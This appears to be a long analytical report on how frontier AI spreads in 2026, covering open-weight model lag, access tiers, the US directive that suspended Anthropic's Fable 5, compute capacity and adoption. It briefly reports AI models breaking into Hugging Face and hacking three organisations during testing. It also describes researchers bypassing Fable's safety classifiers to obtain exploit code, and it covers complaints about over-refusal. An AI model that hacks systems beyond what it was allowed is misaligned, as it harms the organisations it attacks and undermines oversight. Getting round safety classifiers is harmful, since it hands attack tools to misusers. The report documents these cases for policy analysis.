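These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Ergo is the best American open-weight model, but it scores below Kimi, so its six-month lag measures how far behind Amazon is. Anyone who wants the strongest open model can download the Chinese one. The estimates also depend on when they were made, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

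Cybersecurity is a narrower skill, and closed models made some of their largest jumps there in April 2026, so it is plausible that open-weight models lag further behind in it. But the NIST and Barry estimates for the same model differ by two or three months, which suggests the margin of error. The best open-weight models are probably three to four months behind in general ability and four to seven in cybersecurity, as tests measure it.

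The gap in real use may be larger than public tests suggest. Developers can train a model towards well-known tests, and *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Long tasks also reveal weaknesses that short ones miss. AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on individual hacking tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated network where a model must plan and carry out many steps, although AISI has run fewer tests of this second kind. These comparisons leave out systems that leading developers use only internally, and people who run models on their own machines usually have to use weaker ones.

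In other ways, tests make open models look further behind than they are in use. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, whereas a determined user could adapt one to a single job. Open models are also cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Someone who only needs tasks of that difficulty done could use the open model and get the same results for less money.

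The lag in the table also differs from the lead. The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, and the lead is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. They are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones. If closed models passed the open models' present level 4.4 months ago, open models would need only about 3.1 months to reach today's closed level. On the same trends they would overtake closed models in about eleven months, which is hard to believe because their developers depend partly on copying. The forward-looking gap is the one that matters for a race, but nobody can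 measure it in advance.

### Openness and the race

Bostrom uses "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific insights as soon as practicable. He thinks more openness is mostly good in the short run, because many people can use the same idea at almost no extra cost. The effect on the speed of research is less clear, since laboratories would duplicate less work but might also spend less on research if rivals could use the results for free. Even then, the inventor would keep a brief advantage because copying takes time and skill.

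Bostrom is concerned with how close competitors will be to each other when superintelligence arrives. If a safety method adds three months to a project, a developer six months ahead can use it and still finish first, but a developer two months ahead cannot. Openness about code and science brings rivals closer together, which makes it more likely that the winner will have skipped every precaution that would slow the project or reduce performance. It also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits, so Bostrom sees a trade-off. He is more favourable to openness about safety methods and a project's goals, and he would let outsiders contribute to its safety work and supervise its plans.

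The leading American developers have become much more secretive since Bostrom published his analysis of openness in 2017, but they are still only months apart, so secrecy alone has not given any of them a long lead. However, Bostrom's claim is about the effect of more openness when other things stay the same. It is supported by ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind without American work to follow.

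Being first to build a more advanced AI is less profitable when a competitor is close behind, which might discourage companies from racing. This deterrent works for ordinary products, whose makers lose sales once a cheaper copy appears. It fails if developers expect the first superintelligence to determine who holds power, because a lead of a few weeks might then seem worth almost any risk.

### Leaks from a laboratory without people

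Some people who expect a fast takeoff think the spread of know-how would nearly stop once AIs did the research. Hardly any humans would understand the important methods, so there would be few people for a rival to hire or a spy to recruit. Better AI would also help the leading developer keep hackers out. Engineers elsewhere would still take months to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete.

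The argument is convincing about staff, because a rival would gain little by hiring a laboratory's researchers if they no longer knew how its best system worked. Some people would still have access, including executives, security staff and perhaps government inspectors, but they might know little that a rival could use.

A thief who stole the weights of a system that can do AI research would gain the equivalent of the laboratory's entire research staff, and could set copies to work on a successor. Stealing today's models would not provide such a staff. Fewer people would be able to leak the more capable system's weights, but any leak would pass on much more. The thief would still need chips, and with a tenth of the leader's supply could run only about a tenth as many copies.

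Most of the other ways this ability spreads don't depend on leaks. Training would keep getting cheaper, and another developer might still release its weights. As long as the leader sold its system, rivals could train their own models on its outputs and learn from its products what was possible, as they did from o1. The leader could avoid that by selling nothing, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

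Developers behind the leader would also use AI to do research, so they would copy advances faster than they do now. Suppose a follower now needs six months to copy an advance, and AI then makes the leader's research ten times as fast and the follower's copying three times as fast. The follower would need only two months, but in that time the leader would make as much progress as it used to make in twenty months, so the follower would fall further behind. The follower could close the gap only when the leader's progress slowed.

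## Who decides who may use the strongest models

A leading developer's decision about who gets a new model affects its rivals as well as its sales, because rivals can copy only what the developer lets them see. The developer normally makes that decision alone. In June 2026 the US government took over part of it, first from Anthropic and then from OpenAI.

### Levels of access

| Level of access | Who can use the model | Example from 2026 | What the developer weighs |
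|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff and the AI agents they run | Anthropic's Mythos from February to early April | Secrecy and time for safety work, against lost sales |
| Approved partners | Organisations that pass the developer's checks | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.2 | Help for defenders and scientists, against leaks and misuse |
| Public version with safeguards | Anyone who pays, except on blocked subjects | Fable 5, Fable 5.2 | Revenue, against misuse and frustrated customers |
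| Ordinary paid access | Anyone who pays, with lighter safeguards | Opus 5.5 | Revenue, against copying by rivals |

Even at the last level of access, security teams must apply to use the advanced hacking abilities of Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Only open-weight models can be used without anyone controlling access.

Each time developers widen access to a model, they earn more revenue but also let in more people who might misuse it. In 2026, the misuse that worried them most was hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Many organisations take weeks to install a fix after someone publishes a flaw, so an attacker with such a tool could easily exploit it before then.

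Anthropic's solution was to give the model to defenders first. On 7 April it announced Mythos Preview and gave about 50 vetted organisations access, with $100 million of free use, to find flaws in important software, according to the software blog Build Fast with AI (2026). By June it had expanded this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 200 organisations, including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. Despite the vetting, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches.

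Companies that hold a model back risk losing ground to competitors. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week of delay gives rivals a chance to release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without them. Rodriguez adds that OpenAI released its Astra model even though safety testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe. But on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

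### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, are the same underlying model. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Everyone else could buy Fable 5 at twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models.

Much of the difference lies in the classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of dangerous hacking work. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these extra refusals a safety margin. A user who slightly fools the classifiers will usually get only material from inside the margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained.

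The public therefore has nearly the full model for some purposes and a much weaker one for others. An accountant loses almost nothing by using Fable, but a security researcher without approval gets refusals in the subject where the model is strongest. Since July, Anthropic has passed requests that Fable's classifiers block to the older Opus 4.8. The gap can narrow as the classifiers improve. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, needlessly blocks about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 did in early tests, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

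### The June order

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer their strongest models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Fable 5 came out a week later. American officials and the British AI Security Institute had already helped Anthropic test its safeguards.

On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, wherever it happens. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale. Developers may now need a way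 to establish their users' nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, as Anthropic complained the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the concern to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

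Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, foreigners could still use other models to do everything Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do. But the government could reasonably have worried about what else the method might get Fable to do, and Anthropic itself says nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to such tricks. Officials have not published their evidence, so outsiders can't judge how serious the risk was.

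The order did not mention Mythos Preview, the older model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell to the public. At least some Glasswing members kept using it throughout, according to Techzine, while the public lost access to the version with the strongest safeguards.

The government reversed itself in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again (Reuters, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic no longer needed an export licence, though other organisations still needed one. The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It would offer the model to a small group of vetted partners and tell the authorities who they were.

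The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, after nineteen days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stops Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also refuses more harmless requests during routine programming. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future releases. Anthropic also promised officials early access to any model that clearly advances abilities relevant to national security, and computing power for their own tests.

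### Government as gatekeeper

The list of 26 June drew more criticism than the ban. "No one knows how these companies are picked," said John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, who thought the list gave the government too much power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." A place on the list has commercial value as well as security benefits, because an approved bank can search its systems for flaws with a better tool than an unapproved competitor has.

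Developers also pick customers, and Anthropic had been choosing who could use Mythos since April without publishing exact criteria. A bank that Anthropic turns away can still try OpenAI, but not if the government sets the list for every developer.

Some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had retaliated by putting it on a national security blacklist. But officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and they had no such quarrel with OpenAI, so a grudge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it may have affected how abruptly the government acted.

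Anthropic argues that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent process and technical standards. No agreed standard exists for judging how bad a bypass is, so Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft's criteria are how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. A government might still want the power to act before scoring is finished. The companies writing the standard also all sell models or computing services.

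Kate Koren, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the partial return of Mythos a practical interim step. She warned that the longer American companies lack a system for releasing new models widely, the more likely China is to catch up. Withholding a model could also make catching up harder, because rivals can't train on the outputs of a model that nobody can buy. An interruption of a few weeks probably makes little difference either way.

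### The encryption precedent

Governments have tried to keep software from foreigners before. In the 1990s the United States, Britain and others used export controls to restrict strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had illegally exported munitions, then dropped the case.

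US export controls on encryption failed because anyone in the world could get strong encryption for free. According to the Solicitors Journal (2026), the controls put American technology companies at a disadvantage and brought no real security benefit. People now routinely protect their connections and stored files with methods that the controls barred American firms from exporting.

A frontier model is easier to withhold than the encryption program PGP was. PGP was small enough to run on a home computer, and once users had a copy they no longer needed its creator, Phil Zimmermann. The strongest American models stay in data centres that their developers control or rent, and customers only send requests and receive answers. The developer can cut customers off the same day, as Anthropic did. Someone who stole the model would still need a data centre to run it.

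These protections are weaker against the adversaries governments fear most, since a hostile state can afford the hardware and may be able to steal the weights. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, a ban on selling a hosted model delays access to comparable hacking tools by only about that long.

Such a delay helps those who have a plan for it, such as the Glasswing partners, who can find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool. A government that wants to keep another state from ever having the ability gains much less from four to seven months, unless AI is improving so fast that a few months is a decisive lead.

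### Reactions in Europe and China

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Project Glasswing, but in the week after the order it learned that access was no longer possible. ENISA helps to defend the computer systems of American allies, so the rule excluded the kind of user the programme was meant to help. Techzine infers that Anthropic was deciding case by case with the export rules in mind, but nobody outside the company knows its criteria.

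Earlier in June the European Commission had proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would fund AI research and data centres in Europe and steer public purchasing towards European cloud providers. The American order gave supporters of the act a convenient argument, because it showed that a foreign government could switch off a service that European firms depended on. Money alone may not end that dependence, since the models of Europe's leading developer, France's Mistral, are well behind the American ones.

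Customers who lose access also have little legal protection. Lawyers have found that AI providers' standard terms often treat a government order as an event beyond the provider's control. The provider can then stop the service, and the customer usually still has to pay. The *Solicitors Journal* advises firms not to build a critical process around one model they might lose overnight.

China may be moving towards limits of its own. According to an opinion column in Business Standard, its Ministry of Commerce met large technology companies over the summer to discuss whether and how to restrict exports of their best models. Chinese legal scholars have also discussed a law that would let the government keep frontier systems inside the country or withhold them from the public. The evidence for these discussions is second-hand, and Chinese developers have kept releasing strong open-weight models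 since then.

A Chinese restriction would matter more to the rest of the world than the American one did. Like PGP in the 1990s, Chinese open-weight models are a free alternative that American rules cannot reach. If both governments kept their best models at home, companies elsewhere would have to rely on whatever models the two allowed abroad, or on the smaller number of open models from other countries.

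### The November pause

Since the summer, Anthropic has widened access to Mythos by its own rules. On 21 August it added Mythos 5 to its Claude Security product so that more defenders could benefit from the model without general access to it (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Security teams and life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens (a token is a few characters of text) and $40 per million output tokens, so customers gain access by passing the checks rather than by paying more.

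On 30 November, by contrast, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers got better at catching misuse. He also announced a six-week delay in training, which postpones the next model, whereas the release pause restricts finished models to the company and approved users. Fable 5.2 stays on sale. Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough, and no outsider can require it to resume releases or to keep waiting.

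According to Scripps News, Amodei also introduced a rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research, the work of making later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The wait is meant to give people some time to examine a new model before it helps build the next one.

A two-week wait is a small interruption at the present pace. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between 9 June and 9 November, which is a new version about every eleven weeks. If each version counted as an advance, a two-week wait would keep capabilities researchers on the previous one about 18 per cent of the time. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. At the same rate of release, a 60-day wait would keep researchers on an older version nearly four fifths of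 the time, and with a 90-day wait they would never have the newest. If progress sped up and a new model came out every month, even a 14-day wait would keep them on an older version almost half of the time.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody checks whether Anthropic keeps to the rule, and that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research. Safety research is hard to separate from other work. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment work, but it also makes the model more useful for building its successor. Amodei suggests that an independent evaluator could judge such cases. Anthropic already has evaluators working inside the company, so it could ask them to report on the 14 days without waiting for a law.

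### What developers have and the public does not

The release pause does not by itself slow research inside the company, but it lengthens the time in which staff have a model that customers can't buy. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios in November, and the report described the companies' unreleased models as far more capable than their public ones. Their results support this. An unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

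A developer's staff can also get more out of a model that is already on sale. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Anthropic's scientists sped up their protein design work roughly tenfold by using Mythos 5 without the public safeguards. A biologist elsewhere who paid for Fable 5 got the same model, but with safeguards that restricted its use.

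Suppose the ability of models doubles every six months, and a developer keeps each new model to itself for four months. Its staff then use models about 1.6 times as able as any its customers can buy. If open-weight models take another four months to match the product on sale, their users are eight months behind the developer's staff, a factor of about 2.5. If ability doubled every month, the same eight months would be a factor of 256.

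Some employees at both companies want to widen this gap deliberately by offering the strongest systems only through scientific or business applications. This would keep dangerous abilities from most people who might abuse them, but the few people who run each company would still have them and might use them to seize power. It would also not prevent accidents during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not by itself make it safe.

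The American scheme of June does not clearly cover a model that its developer never releases, because it invites developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before they release it to partners. The ban of 12 June did apply inside Anthropic, but only because some of its staff were foreign. Amodei has proposed a law to cover internal use, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Companies would have to assess the risks before using a new frontier model internally, and regulators could forbid that use even if the company never meant to sell the model.

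## How many copies can run, and how much of the economy uses them

A customer with permission to use a model still needs a chip to run it. Copying the software costs almost nothing, but each running copy takes up some of a chip's time and memory. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers so it could keep its computing power for existing ones, according to Tom's Hardware.

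### Counting the copies

A copy here means one running session of a model with a task of its own. Models produce text in tokens, so a rough count needs only three numbers:

copies = chips × tokens per second from each chip ÷ tokens per second for each copy

Suppose a company has a million chips that each produce 500 tokens per second, and each copy works at 50 tokens per second, several times faster than people read. Each chip then runs ten copies, and the company runs ten million, or one for every 800 people on Earth. If everyone got an equal turn, each person would have a copy for about twelve and a half minutes a week.

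Suppose the company trains a better model that needs ten times as much compute per token. Each chip can then run only one copy, so the company has a million copies, one for every 8,000 people, and each person's share of a copy's time falls to 76 seconds a week.

Measurements can replace some of these assumptions. The testing company Artificial Analysis replays the work of real coding agents (models that carry out long programming tasks on their own) and counts how many a system can serve at once at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for Nvidia's GB300 and 1.4 for its older H200, both running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model.

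The strongest models need far more compute than that. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many GB300s or equivalent chips the industry could produce from 2025 to 2027 and multiplied this by the number of agents each chip can run. They based the chip estimate on projected shipments of the fast memory that limits production. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises the results as 30 to 170 million copies of frontier models, including 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 57.5 copies per chip, 1.9 billion copies would take about 33 million chips, each of which could run only about one to five copies of a frontier model.

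| What a million chips run | Copies per chip | Copies in all | People per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example model | 10 | 10 million | 800 |
| A model needing ten times the compute | 1 | 1 million | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s | 57.5 | 57.5 million | About 140 |
| Frontier models of 2026 on GB300s | About 1 to 5 | About 1 to 5 million | About 1,600 to 8,000 |

The owner can also run more copies by making each one slower. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) sets speed targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second for DeepSeek V4 Pro. By the formula, slowing every copy from 180 to 20 tokens per second would allow nine times as many copies. The real gain is larger, because a chip that serves more sessions at once produces more tokens in total.

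These counts are rough. Epoch AI's model of chip performance, which accounts for memory and the connections between chips, puts a GB300 at 8 times the performance of an H200, while the DeepSeek figures above put it at 41 times. Part of the difference probably comes from tuning, since Nvidia submitted its own settings for the GB300 and Artificial Analysis had to work out settings for the H200 itself. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a GB300 running Kimi K3 delivered only about half the performance that Epoch AI's model predicted. A count of copies for a system that nobody has built could be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

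An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 full-time employees. Li and Bye therefore estimate that the frontier agents that could run on chips made by the end of 2027 would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time workers. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, the revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. So the supply of computing power could easily exceed demand, at least at current prices.

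### What more copies are worth

*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 forum post, considers what would happen when AI first matched people across most kinds of work. It argues that if such a system were expensive to run, the world would look almost the same the day after. If it were cheap enough to run a hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, the effect would be similar to doubling the American workforce.

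A superintelligence that needed a lot of compute might therefore reach the public slowly even if its owner wanted to sell it to everyone. But a million copies, though very few for eight billion people, would be an enormous research staff for a laboratory that employs a few thousand. The shortage would probably not last long. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year, for three years. At that rate, a model that is ten times too expensive for some purpose becomes affordable in about eleven months.

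More copies do not necessarily make a group more capable. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents solve many problems faster but help much less with harder ones, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. If so, a billion copies of a 2026 model would not amount to a superintelligence. Naam acknowledges that few experiments support this claim, and none comes close to a million agents. Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is some evidence against Naam's claim, though it is hard to tell how much the swarm added to what the underlying model could do.

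Naam's argument matters more for who gets ahead than for how much work gets done. An owner with ten times as many copies as its rival could run ten times as many customer service desks, but might be only slightly better at a problem neither has solved.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed on low-precision operations. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of around 20 million. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024.

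Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would be roughly 14 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which uses customs records to trace chips, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself. By any of these estimates, the United States has at least five times as much as China.

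China's largest sites are also small by American standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI examined in November 2026, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power. Colossus 2 draws about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so Huawei's chips at Horinger provide about 40 per cent as much computing capacity per megawatt. Epoch AI expects the site to reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. The constraint seems to be the supply of chips rather than electricity or buildings. Tom's Hardware notes that China can put up a one-gigawatt building much faster than it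 can produce the chips to fill it.

The companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had for research, training and running their models in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Mostly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
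| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Mostly Amazon and Google |
| Meta | 1.0 million | Mostly its own |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | Mostly its own |

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain, because Google and Meta don't reveal how they divide their chips. Together the five developers used about 6 million chips, less than a third of the world's stock. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers and products such as advertising and search.

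A company that rents chips from cloud companies can decide who uses its model, but it depends on them to run it. Amazon and Google could in principle slow Anthropic down by refusing to renew its contracts, although they would lose a very large customer. A government that wanted to control a superintelligence could pressure a few cloud companies instead of the developer.

Ownership is becoming more concentrated while the total grows quickly. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Its capacity to run agents grew faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, because new chips have more and faster memory. Growth in agent capacity will probably slow. The move from the H200 to the GB300 multiplied each chip's capacity by eight in Epoch AI's model, but the next generation should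 only about double it.

### Selling compute, using it or spending it on research

The owner of a million chips can rent them to other companies, run its own products on them, or use them for research on its next model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* finds all three uses at the big technology companies but cannot rank them by size. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic, trains its Gemini models and uses AI to choose which ads people see.

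Renting and selling bring in money now, and research may bring in more later. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after using a larger share for research in 2024. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its revenue, which Stewart puts at $65 billion a year, helps cover that spending.

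An owner of AI chips should move them from customers to its own research whenever another hour of research is worth more than the rent. At present, renting is often worth more. SpaceX, for example, has its own AI developer but rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of that developer's rivals.

The balance could change if the model became a better researcher than the people who built it. Suppose the company in the earlier example runs ten million copies and sells the use of half of them. If its managers believe that using those five million copies for research would bring the next breakthrough three months sooner, customers would have to offer more than those three months are worth to the company to keep them. Few customers could do that during an intelligence explosion. The public might then lose access to a superintelligence, or get only a little of it at a very high price,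 even if no rule or government order restricted it.

Competition discourages a developer from keeping its AI for its own use, because customers would take their money to a rival. A developer would therefore be most likely to do this if it had a long lead, or enough cash or state funding to do without sales.

### Breadth and depth of use

Breadth is the number of people or firms that use a technology, and depth is how much they use it and for what. Nearly everyone can use a technology that still does little of the world's work.

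The number of people using AI has grown extremely fast. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Adding these totals together would overcount users, because many people use both. Microsoft estimates that 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3 per cent in the previous quarter, and that the share exceeded 30 per cent in 26 economies.

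Microsoft's estimate measures how many people use AI, but not how much each of them uses it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a programmer who runs ten agents all day can each count as one user. The estimate does apply an activity threshold, but according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), the threshold covers people's overall tracked activity, not the time they spend on AI tools. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), the estimate also misses AI features inside other software, such as office programs.

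About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and in computing and publishing more than 60 per cent do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it every day.

The number of copies needed depends on how heavily each person uses AI, as well as how many people use it. If 1.2 billion people each kept a model busy for ten minutes a week, about 1.2 million copies would be running on average. One agent that runs around the clock uses as much computing as a thousand of those people. If every American knowledge worker ran a single frontier agent through the working day, up to 100 million agents would run at once, which could be most of what the chips made by the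 end of 2027 can support, or possibly more.

The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, which analyses how people use Claude, compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of population, India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's was 0.2 times, so a working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria on average. People in countries with little use mostly wanted help with coding, while people in countries with heavy use also applied it to education, science and much else. Despite its low use per person, India ranked second only to the United States in total use in the January 2026 edition. Income per head still explained most of the gap between countries, though use per person was becoming more alike across American states. The index covers only Anthropic's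 customers, so it gives little information about places where people mainly use ChatGPT or Chinese models.

### Early arrival and shallow use

Older technologies spread in a similar way. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2018) measures how long major technologies of the last two centuries took to reach different countries and, separately, how intensively people there used them in the long run. Poor countries used to wait much longer than rich ones for new technologies. That gap has shrunk, but the gap in intensity of use has grown. In the paper's growth model, these two changes account for about 80 per cent of the widening of the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

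AI seems to fit this pattern even more sharply than electricity or the telephone did. People can use a chatbot on any phone with a connection the day it is released, so the delay in arrival has almost disappeared, but using AI heavily costs money. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a copy that writes 50 tokens per second for eight hours costs about $58, not counting the tokens it reads. A firm in New York would find that cheap next to a salary, but it is probably several times the daily pay of most office workers in Lagos.

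Falling prices will widen access to today's abilities. If the cost of a fixed level of performance keeps falling thirteenfold a year, the same day's work will cost about $4.50 in late 2027. By then, richer users will have moved on to a better model at something like the old price. Whether that matters depends on the job. A village clinic may need only last year's model, but an exporter has to compete with firms that use this year's.

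### Whether institutions set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. They distinguish inventing new methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and expect each step to have its own delays. A hospital adopting AI, for example, has to learn how often the system fails, settle who is liable when it does, train its staff and rewrite its procedures, and a higher benchmark score doesn't make any of this faster.

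Narayanan and Kapoor's historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained very little. The big gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. On AI, they cite a survey from August 2024, in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

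Software is a hard test for this argument because programmers adopted AI earlier than almost anyone, and most need no regulator's approval. Yet the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match the releases.

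A gap of that size can arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose writing code is 36 per cent of the work of a release, and the rest is planning, reviewing, testing and deciding what to ship. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes 77 per cent as long, and the same team can produce 30 per cent more releases. Even if the coding took no time, the team could produce only 56 per cent more.

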